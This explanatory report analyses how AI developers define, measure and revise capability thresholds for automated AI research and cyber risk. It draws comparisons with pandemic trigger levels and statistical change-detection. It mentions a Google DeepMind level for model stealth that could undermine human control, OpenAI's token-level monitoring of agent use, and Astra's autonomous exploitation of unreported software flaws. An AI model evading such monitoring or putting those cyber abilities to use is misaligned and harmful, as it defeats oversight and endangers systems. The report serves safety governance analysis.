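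Anthropic defines a dramatic acceleration as a doubling of the rate of progress in AI capabilities as a whole, meaning two years' worth of progress in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would therefore not be enough. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase, and continued progress must seem likely to bring even more acceleration.

Anthropic changed this definition twice within five months. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. After readers noted that this wording was unclear, Anthropic published a more precise definition in April that compared the rate of progress with the rate it would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to research.

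This left unclear whether the threshold would be crossed if progress stayed constant or slowed, but would have been much slower without AI. In July Anthropic decided that it would not be, because there could be good reason to expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate. To cross the threshold, the rate of progress now also has to be double the fastest rate the company observed over at least three model generations before AI contributed significantly.

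Suppose a capability index used to rise 10 points a year, but would now rise only 5 without AI because new ideas have become harder to find. With AI's help, it still rises 10. Under the April definition the rate has doubled, whereas under the July definition the index would have to rise 20 points a year. (The numbers are invented.)

Under the July definition, the company can compare progress with a historical record, and not only with an estimate of what would have happened without AI. But the definition can also hide a growing dependence on AI. If the other obstacles in this example eased and unaided progress returned to 10 points a year, AI's help could quickly raise the total to 20. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

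METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, but the margin of error was too wide to establish whether the rate had doubled. The baseline also came from 2024 and 2025, when AI may already have been contributing to research.

Google DeepMind has made its threshold less specific. In version 2.0, one critical capability level covered models that had accelerated AI progress substantially ("e.g. 2x" from the 2020–2024 rate) or could do so. Version 3.1 gives no figure or baseline period, and this level now applies only after a model has accelerated progress. A separate level covers models that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities.

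OpenAI set a much higher bar in its April 2025 framework. A model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it meets either of two indicators. The leading indicator is that the model is a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator is that, for several months, improvements as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 take a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. At the Critical level, OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

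The lagging indicator can be criticized for firing only after years' worth of progress. If "several months" means six, AI makes two and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace before OpenAI has to stop, not counting the time it takes to reach five times that pace. The leading indicator may not fire much earlier, because a superhuman research scientist could already speed up research greatly. At OpenAI's lower level, High, a model helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. By then the company expects to have made significant progress on safety research and security, but the only safeguard it requires at that level is stronger security.

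Forethought's proposal distinguishes more clearly between the warning sign, set at twice the 2020–23 pace of software progress, and the threshold of concern, set at three times that pace. If the training compute needed for a given capability used to halve every 12 months, it would halve every 4 months at the threshold of concern. Better algorithms alone would then multiply effective compute by 8 each year. Forethought thinks this pace would probably require AI to automate more than three quarters of research tasks.

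A developer would measure its software progress every two months to detect the warning sign. If the pace had doubled, the developer would pause at least temporarily while it investigated why, using staff surveys and randomised trials of how much AI helps its researchers. Forethought also suggests that a developer work out how fast it can advance safely and commit to that speed limit. But the developer could exceed the limit to avoid falling behind a less cautious competitor, or adopt a higher limit later. Forethought describes the whole proposal as a rough research note.

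### One threshold for all developers

Anterola and colleagues looked for a threshold that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI could all accept. They proposed that, at a minimum, a developer crosses the threshold when a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months. Individual companies could adopt stricter thresholds.

They argue that this matches both Anthropic's doubling over a year and OpenAI's fivefold speed-up, if OpenAI's "several months" means three. A company working at double speed for a year makes 24 months' worth of progress, 12 more than usual. A company working at five times normal speed for three months makes 15 months' worth, also 12 more than usual.

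| Rule | Speed-up | Time it must last | Extra progress by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 2x | 1 year, or earlier if the company expects the doubling | 12 months' worth |
| OpenAI, Critical level | 5x | "several months" | 12 months' worth after three months, 24 after six |
| Forethought, main warning sign | 2x | 18 months | 18 months' worth |
| Forethought, if AI is very likely the cause | 2x | 6 months | 6 months' worth |
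| Anterola and colleagues | 5x | 3 months | 12 months' worth |

To apply their rule, Anterola and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index. They compare a company's newest frontier model with one that it released at least three months earlier:

r = (C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

C₁ and C₂ are the two models' scores, and t₁ and t₂ are their release dates. The company crosses the threshold when r is at least five times the baseline rate, r₀.

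The baseline must come from a fixed period. Suppose progress speeds up by 30% every year and the company always compares the current year with the previous one. The ratio then stays at 1.3, even though after seven years progress is more than six times as fast as at the start. With a fixed baseline, the company would cross the fivefold threshold in the seventh year.

Anterola and colleagues applied the rule to Claude Mythos Preview. Their baseline was the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when Anthropic's models gained 16 points. The models also gained 16 points in the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, which is about 2.7 times as fast and well below the fivefold threshold. With Anthropic's earlier trend of 13.6 points a year as the baseline, the ratio would be 3.2.

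The proposed rule does not require anyone to prove that AI caused the speed-up, which is one of the hardest judgements in Anthropic's definition. Anterola and colleagues point out that faster progress increases other AI risks whatever its cause. A fivefold speed-up is also hard to confuse with noise. If each score had a standard error of 2 points (an invented figure), the speed-up ratio measured over three months would have a standard error of about 0.7. Ordinary progress would then appear to have doubled in speed about one time in 14, but would almost never appear five times as fast.

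Large accelerations may never cross such a high threshold. A company whose progress remained at four times the old pace would make four years' worth of progress every year without crossing it. The Anthropic and OpenAI thresholds are therefore not equally protective, even though they represent equal amounts of extra progress. The rule is also backward-looking, because the newest model has not yet contributed to research when the company takes the measurement. Anterola and colleagues regard this as a reason for every company to accept the rule as a minimum, but it also makes the rule a poor early warning.

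A company could also avoid crossing the threshold by delaying a release, which makes its progress look slower. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date a model became available inside the company, but outsiders can check this only if auditors have access.

### Testing for a change in the trend

A developer that expects time horizons to double every 131 days would like to know quickly if the doubling time has fallen to 89. A single model above the trend proves little, but several in a row may be significant. The cumulative-sum test adds up such deviations. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for quality control in industry. It has four steps:

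1. Measure how far each new model is above or below the old trend, in doublings.
2. Subtract an allowance, usually half the size of the shift worth detecting.
3. Add the result to a running total, and reset the total to zero if it becomes negative.
4. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a level chosen in advance.

In symbols, the running total after model t is

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k)

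where x(t) is the model's deviation from the old trend and k is the allowance. The next table uses invented measurements of one model a month after growth has sped up, with an allowance of 0.25 doublings.

| Model | Doublings above old trend | After subtracting 0.25 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.65 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −0.35 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
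| 5 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 1.75 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 1.05 | 2.95 |

The test fires at the sixth model with an alarm level of 1 and at the eighth with a level of 2. The higher level causes fewer false alarms. Suppose that models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling, roughly what METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 implies. If growth has not changed, a level of 1 gives a false alarm about once in 39 models on average, or about every three years, while a level of 2 gives one about every 28 years.

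Raising the alarm level from 1 to 2 delays the alarm by only one model, from the seventh to the eighth, if the doubling time falls from 131 to 89 days and scatter is ignored. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that when false alarms must be rare, no test has a substantially shorter average delay in the worst case. His proof covers a sudden shift between two known distributions, which is simpler than a gradual departure from a trend.

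Eight months is still too long for the developer in the example. Suppose growth speeds up on the day its model passes the 9.4-hour trigger level. The horizon reaches the 40-hour threshold of concern after 186 days, but the test does not fire until about day 244, almost two months later.

Estimating the new doubling time takes even longer. With one model a month and the same scatter, the developer needs about ten months of data before the difference between 89-day and 131-day doubling equals two standard errors. That is longer than the nine-month response time. Even then, if the true doubling time is 89 days, the estimate has only about a 50% chance of differing from 131 days by at least two standard errors. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 14 months of data.

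Larger changes are easier to detect. If the doubling time were halved, from 131 days to about 65, six months of data would be enough for a difference of two standard errors. Halving the scatter would have a similar effect on the original comparison. Testing two models a month instead of one would only shorten the time needed from ten months to about eight, and the benefit would be even smaller if the same flawed tasks distorted every result.

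Epidemic planners can measure growth much faster because they receive data every day. To distinguish a doubling time of three days from one of six at two standard errors, they need about four days of data when there are about 100 hospital admissions a day, and up to ten days when there are about four. Both are well within the city's three-week response time, but admissions lag infections, so the measured growth rate is already out of date.

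An AI developer therefore can't wait for statistical proof before it prepares for moderately faster growth. The tests are more useful for catching a large change or showing that an assumption made months earlier was wrong.

### Monitor-and-adapt planning

Planners in other fields have developed methods for changes they cannot reliably measure or predict. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares two approaches for governments. Under "predict-then-act", a government ranks risks by likelihood and impact and prepares for the highest expected harm. Under "monitor-and-adapt", it builds abilities that would help in many possible futures and revises its plans when conditions reach signposts set in advance. Planners have used monitor-and-adapt methods in American defence and Dutch flood protection.

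Mengesha and colleagues use Britain's pandemic planning to show the weakness of relying on prediction. An influenza pandemic was at the top of the government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the government did not plan for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, such as COVID-19. A pandemic did occur, but it differed enough from the predicted one to make the response ineffective.

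Capability thresholds avoid part of this problem, because a developer can decide who must act and how without predicting when. But the people responsible must already have the means to act when a model crosses the threshold. In a pilot study, Mengesha and colleagues rated government abilities against a range of AI crises and judged that governments could not use most of these abilities in time without preparing beforehand. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highly under nearly every decision rule they tried, which suggests that governments could start on these before they agree on how much risk to accept. The evidence is preliminary, because the team rated only 13 of 65 abilities and did so itself.

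An AI developer can similarly start early on work that will be useful however fast capabilities grow, such as building monitoring systems and recruiting specialists. If this work accounts for 100 of the 153 days that the safeguards take to build, doing it in advance cuts the developer's response time from 274 days to 174.

| Doubling time | Trigger level without preparation | Trigger level with preparation |
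|---|---|---|
| 131 days | 9.4 hours | 15.9 hours |
| 89 days | 4.7 hours | 10.3 hours |

With preparation, the developer can wait longer at either growth rate, and a mistake about the rate matters less because the two trigger levels differ by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 2.

The developer can use signposts to decide when to take the remaining steps. For example, it could switch to monthly tests when the time left falls to 18 months, and start to build the remaining safeguards when the time left falls to the response time. If two models in a row were far above the trend, the developer would use its fastest plausible growth rate until it had better data. It could act as soon as it passed a signpost, without first establishing whether the trend had changed.

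### Verification and the risk of manipulation

The main objection to moving triggers is that outsiders cannot easily check them. An outsider can check a fixed level just by comparing the measured value with the published one, but checking a moving level also requires knowing which growth rate the developer used, how it estimated that rate, and how long it expects the response to take.

These choices give a developer considerable freedom. In the running example, METR's January 2026 data give a trigger level of 15.2 hours if the analysis starts in 2019, 9.4 hours if it starts in 2023 and 4.7 hours if it starts in 2024. A developer that chooses the starting date after testing a new model could defend any of these levels. Rate-based thresholds leave even more room for judgement if the developer must also decide whether AI caused an acceleration.

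Existing frameworks do little to restrict this freedom. An analysis titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Mengesha and colleagues warn that without verification and enforcement, commercial pressure tends to outweigh voluntary restraint.

Anthropic promises external review when a risk report covers a model past the company's automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. But Anthropic decides whether a model has passed the threshold, so the requirement applies only after the company has made the judgement that outsiders would most want to check. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can request a review at other times.

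A developer can answer much of the objection by publishing a formula instead of a fixed trigger level. The formula would specify the data, the starting date, the percentile of the growth rate, the response time and the dates for recalculating the trigger. Anyone with the same data would get the same trigger level. Outsiders would still need results for unreleased models, because an acceleration can show up late in public releases.

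Fixed levels can also be less dependable than they look. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both withdrew their published 6x buffers. When faster growth makes a fixed level too high or its test schedule too slow, the developer has to write a new rule, possibly under pressure to release a model. A published formula sets the response to faster growth in advance.

Another safeguard is to let the trigger fall automatically but rise only with an outside reviewer's approval. This prevents a developer from raising the trigger just before a model reaches it. However, measurement errors would gradually push the trigger down, because overestimates of growth could lower it but underestimates could not raise it. The reviewer would therefore have to reconsider the level regularly, for example once a year.

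A simpler compromise combines a moving trigger with a fixed upper limit. In the running example, the developer could set the limit at 9.4 hours. The trigger would fall to 4.7 hours if the doubling time shortened to 89 days, but it would not rise to 15.2 hours if growth appeared to slow. Outsiders without access to the growth data could still check whether the developer had acted by 9.4 hours.

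## Acting on a trigger and changing it afterwards

When a model's test result is close to a threshold of concern, it is often unclear whether the model has crossed it. A developer that waits for proof may act too late, so Anthropic and OpenAI have both started safeguards while still unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold. A developer whose model is close to a threshold also has a motive to change the threshold, and outsiders then have to judge whether its reasons are good.

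### The "cannot rule out" rule

Under a "cannot rule out" rule, a developer treats a model as dangerous until it can show that the model is below the threshold. When Anthropic announced stronger safeguards in May 2025, it explained that its policy required them if a model had reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, work on safeguards begins when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. A model also needs extra safeguards during development if OpenAI forecasts that it will reach the Critical level.

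In the earlier AI example, a developer following such a rule would compare the upper end of its measurement interval, not its best estimate, with the 40-hour threshold. If the upper end is 2.3 times the estimate, as it was for Claude Opus 4.5, the rule fires when the estimate reaches about 17.5 hours. If that estimate is right, the model reaches 40 hours about 156 days later if the horizon doubles every 131 days, or about 106 days later if it doubles every 89. Both periods are too short for a response that takes 274 days.

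The rule protects against measurement error but does not allow for growth during the response. More precise tests shorten the warning. If the upper end were only 1.3 times the estimate, the rule would trigger at about 31 hours, 34 days before the threshold at the faster rate. A developer that relies on the rule needs either nearly finished safeguards or the ability to hold the model back. It can also add an allowance for growth, which Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently far below" permits without specifying how large it should be.

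### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and until May 2025 all its models ran under ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

In February 2025 Anthropic judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet far enough below this threshold to need only ASL-2 safeguards, but the model had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that after that launch the company decided to give its next top model the stronger ASL-3 safeguards, even if it had not established that the model needed them. The company wanted to be prepared and expected the first version of the safeguards to need correcting.

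The next top model, Claude Opus 4, clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related tasks. Some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so the company released it under ASL-3. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, had improved less and stayed under ASL-2.

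The new safeguards included classifiers, separate language models that read questions and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. At first these covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls against model theft. One of them limits how fast data can leave its systems, which would slow a thief because a model's files are so large.

Anthropic had about three months between the two launches, but it had done some of the work earlier. In 2024 it paid outside researchers to look for ways around its defences, and the research behind the classifiers was finished before Opus 4 came out. Three months would have been a much tighter deadline for a company starting from nothing.

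Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. In principle, this limits the harm from a false alarm. But the company noted that working out whether a model is below a threshold takes longer as models approach it, and each new model is usually harder to clear than the last. Safeguards introduced because a model's status is uncertain will therefore tend to stay in place.

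### OpenAI's handling of Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing.

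Other pauses overlapped with this one, so the test results explain only part of the delay to Astra's release. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added on 18 August that the company's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra was some weeks late, first because everything had stopped after the break-in and then because OpenAI took extra time over safety.

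*Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the Critical level on 1 September. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra succeeded far more often on these than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and during these tests it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it took over a computer whose browser opened a prepared web page, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

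The definition refers to "many" critical systems and the published evidence covers only a few, so OpenAI still had to use judgement. Its evidence was better than Anthropic's for Opus 4, though, because testers can let a model attack real software on an isolated computer, while nobody can safely test whether a novice could make a biological weapon.

On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run. By 1 September it considered the safeguards sufficient for release, with the most advanced cyber abilities limited at first to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

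The April 2025 framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August the company stopped only the work that did not meet its new controls. It could defend this by arguing that it had not yet confirmed that the Critical level had been reached, or that the new controls were the required standard. Under a stricter reading of "cannot rule out", the doubt itself would have counted as reaching the level, and OpenAI would have stopped development until the standard existed.

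### How much warning each case gave

The table sets these two cases beside OpenAI's biology safeguards of 2025.

| Case | First public warning | Safeguards in place | Time between | Crossing confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | February 2025 | 17 July 2025 | about 20 weeks | No |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | February 2025 | May 2025 | about 12 weeks | Not at launch |
| OpenAI, Astra | 7 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 25 days | Yes |

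In the two cases from 2025, the warning came from an earlier model that was still below the threshold, which is how a safety buffer should work. In the third case, it came from Astra itself, which turned out to be over the threshold. OpenAI had 25 days to prepare for misuse by outsiders because it could postpone the release. But it had no warning of damage that Astra might do from inside the company, since staff were already training and testing the model when the alarm came.

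OpenAI had an earlier signal. In February 2026, about six months before the announcement on Astra, it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had defined High as a danger in its own right, but the level also served in effect as a trigger level for Critical. OpenAI says it strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch after February. Without that work, 25 days would probably not have been enough.

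### Graded responses

An early trigger costs much less if each alarm leads first to closer testing instead of the full response. As an invented example, suppose that full safeguards cost 100 units, an extra round of tests costs 5, and one in four early alarms is real. A developer would spend 400 units for each real danger if it responded fully to every alarm, but 120 if it tested first, provided that the tests correctly identified the real alarms.

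The trigger level has to allow for the time the extra tests take. If they take 30 days and the time horizon doubles every 89 days, the trigger must be about a fifth lower, which in the earlier example means 3.7 hours instead of 4.7. WHO divides its response to meningitis in a similar way, with an alert level and an epidemic level.

AI developers call such an early level a checkpoint. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic set one at the ability to complete software tasks that take a skilled person two to eight hours. If a model reached it, the company would test the model further and prepare safeguards faster.

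In April 2026, Flynn and colleagues announced tracked capability levels for Google DeepMind. These differ from checkpoints and alert thresholds because each level marks a smaller harm that deserves its own response. Reaching a level leads to an assessment and mitigations proportionate to the harm.

Of the two tracked levels so far, the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has almost the same definition as the critical level above it, but with "significant" harm instead of "severe". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company for not explaining the difference. If assessors cannot tell significant harm from severe harm, a model may reach both levels at the same time, and the lower level gives no extra warning.

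The other tracked level concerns stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to act unnoticed and to understand its own circumstances. A model reaches this level when Google DeepMind can't rule out that these abilities significantly undermine human control. Building the "cannot rule out" rule into the definition is cautious, but the same review finds the wording vague and says it is unclear which tests would determine whether a model has reached the level.

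The monitoring OpenAI described in August 2026 combines both ideas on a scale of minutes. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators that use more computation. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation it covers. Running the most computation-heavy investigators on everything would presumably add much more.

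### The 2009 influenza phases

WHO's response to the 2009 H1N1 influenza shows the problem with tying a trigger to the wrong quantity. Its plan had six phases, and the highest depended on geographical spread, regardless of how many people became seriously ill. That phase required sustained outbreaks in at least two countries of one WHO region and in at least one country of another.

WHO declared phase 6 on 11 June 2009, even though its director-general, Margaret Chan, said most patients recovered quickly, often without treatment. The declaration was correct by the plan's definition. But many governments had prepared for a far deadlier virus, and some had vaccine contracts that took effect with phase 6. France ordered 94 million doses and cancelled 50 million of them in January 2010.

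Fatimah Dawood and colleagues later estimated that the pandemic killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, most of them under 65. But it did not cause the harm that governments had planned for, so in that respect the trigger was a false alarm. A graded response would have suited it better, in which governments prepared once the virus was spreading and took the expensive steps only if it proved severe.

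The dispute that followed was partly about the definition of a pandemic. A page on WHO's website had described pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths and illness. WHO removed this wording in May 2009, a few weeks before it declared phase 6, and gave no explanation. Critics accused the organisation of lowering the threshold for declaring a pandemic, perhaps to benefit vaccine manufacturers.

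An international committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg reviewed the response and reported in 2011. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions and accepted that the formal definition had always been based on spread. But it faulted WHO for changing the text without notice and for being slow to admit its part in the confusion, which had encouraged suspicion. It recommended simpler phases and a way to measure severity. In 2013 WHO advised countries to base their measures on their own risk assessments instead of the global phase.

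### The American COVID-19 levels of February 2022

On 25 February 2022, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed the indicator for its mask advice. Until then, it had recommended masks indoors in any county with at least 50 new cases per 100,000 people in a week. More than 95% of counties were still above that level after the winter's Omicron wave. The new "community levels" also used hospital admissions and the share of beds occupied by COVID-19 patients. The CDC now recommended masks for everyone only at the high level, which a county reached at 20 weekly admissions per 100,000, or at 10 if it also had at least 200 new cases per 100,000. The advice no longer applied to more than two thirds of Americans.

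The CDC's reason was that vaccines and earlier infections had made serious illness much rarer among infected people, so cases no longer predicted the pressure on hospitals. Critics replied that admissions lag infections, so people would put on masks only when a wave was well under way. They also suspected a political motive, because several states had announced the end of their mask rules in the weeks before.

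The Austin plan gives some independent support for the new levels. In a population of 2.2 million, 10 and 20 weekly admissions per 100,000 are about 31 and 63 admissions a day. The city's two strictest stages began at 30 and 50 daily admissions in late 2021, and the modellers had derived the original stages from hospital capacity. So the CDC's levels were not unusually lax for protecting hospitals, although a trigger meant to prevent infections would have to be lower.

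### Anthropic's revisions

In October 2024 Anthropic loosened its policy by dropping the 6x buffer, testing less often, and turning a threshold for autonomous abilities, which had required ASL-3 safeguards, into the checkpoint described above. It had concluded that this degree of autonomy did not by itself call for those safeguards. It also added a threshold for models that could automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

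A graded response is a reasonable replacement when the original level was too cautious. The timing of the change was less reassuring, because a stronger version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a week later and models were getting better at these tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 later had an estimated time horizon of 5.3 hours on METR's task suite, in the middle of the checkpoint's range.

About a week before it launched Claude Opus 4, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with special access who set out to steal a model. The ASL-3 announcement lists better defences against them as future work. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on the day of the launch, pointed out that all such plans are voluntary. Anthropic was cautious in activating ASL-3 before it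 had proof that the standard was needed, but it had just made the standard easier to meet.

The February 2026 rewrite affected the response to every threshold, because Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause if safeguards were not ready. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recalls Anthropic's reasoning that if one developer pauses to put safety measures in place while its rivals carry on, the most careless of them may end up in the lead.

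That argument was just as available in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Anthropic could reply that it was reasonable in 2023 to hope other companies or governments would impose similar rules, and that by 2026 they had not. Critics can answer that a promise to pause has little value if it lapses when a pause becomes likely. Since then, OpenAI has held back Astra, in what Axios thought might be the first such delay over cyber risks, and Anthropic later postponed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The companies made these decisions at the time, so outsiders could not have counted on them.

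### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI's April 2025 framework removed persuasion from the list of tracked dangers. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported in its headline that the company "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk". OpenAI explained that the framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion needs remedies across society. It kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning.

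The same version allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than a right to match competitors, but the least careful company still influences the standard that the others follow.

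A vague standard can also become weaker in practice without any change to its text. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it is very unclear how much assurance the safeguards for High models must provide. If the framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, two very different sets of safeguards could both pass at the same capability threshold.

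In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. It announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, when Astra was already close to that level or past it. Most of the framework dated from 2023, as Axios noted, and OpenAI wanted a broader approach that covered training as well as release. But two weeks after the announcement, it designated Astra as Critical under the old version, which was still in use on 27 October, when Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported on the next Critical model. On 5 November OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

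The delay's one advantage was that OpenAI measured Astra against a definition written 16 months earlier, so nobody can accuse it of moving the threshold to get the result it wanted. However, OpenAI specified and approved the safeguards for the Critical level in the same few weeks that it was preparing the release.

### Separating justified revisions from convenient ones

It is safest to give reasons for changing a trigger level before a result makes the change convenient. A developer can say in advance which inputs to the calculation would justify a revision, such as a new estimate of the threshold of concern or a shorter response time. Austin's change in late 2020 was justified by an input of this kind, because its trigger levels depended on intensive-care capacity, which had fallen. Convenience is also an unlikely motive, since the change made the plan stricter.

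OpenAI's proposal for shared limits based partly on perplexity goes some way towards this. The limits could move as confidence in safety techniques grows and as human abilities develop. But confidence is hard to measure, and a developer under pressure may overestimate its own. A simple precaution is to apply a relaxed level only from the next model onwards, so that the model whose results prompted the change still has to meet the old level.

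Reporting the old level beside the new one shows how much time a revision has gained. Raising a trigger from L₁ to L₂ postpones the response by

d × log2(L₂/L₁)

where d is the doubling time. If the developer in the AI example raised its trigger from 4.7 to 9.4 hours while the horizon doubled every 89 days, it would start its response 89 days later. A changelog tells readers that the level has changed, but they also need to know whether the current model would have crossed the old one. The CDC did well on this test, because it kept publishing its earlier measure of transmission, which hospitals and other healthcare facilities continued to use. WHO's unexplained edit in 2009 failed it.

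Outside review is the strongest check if the reviewers can see enough. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but objects that they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

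The first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, not the choice of thresholds. To judge a revised threshold, reviewers would need its dated drafts and the test results staff had seen when they wrote each draft.
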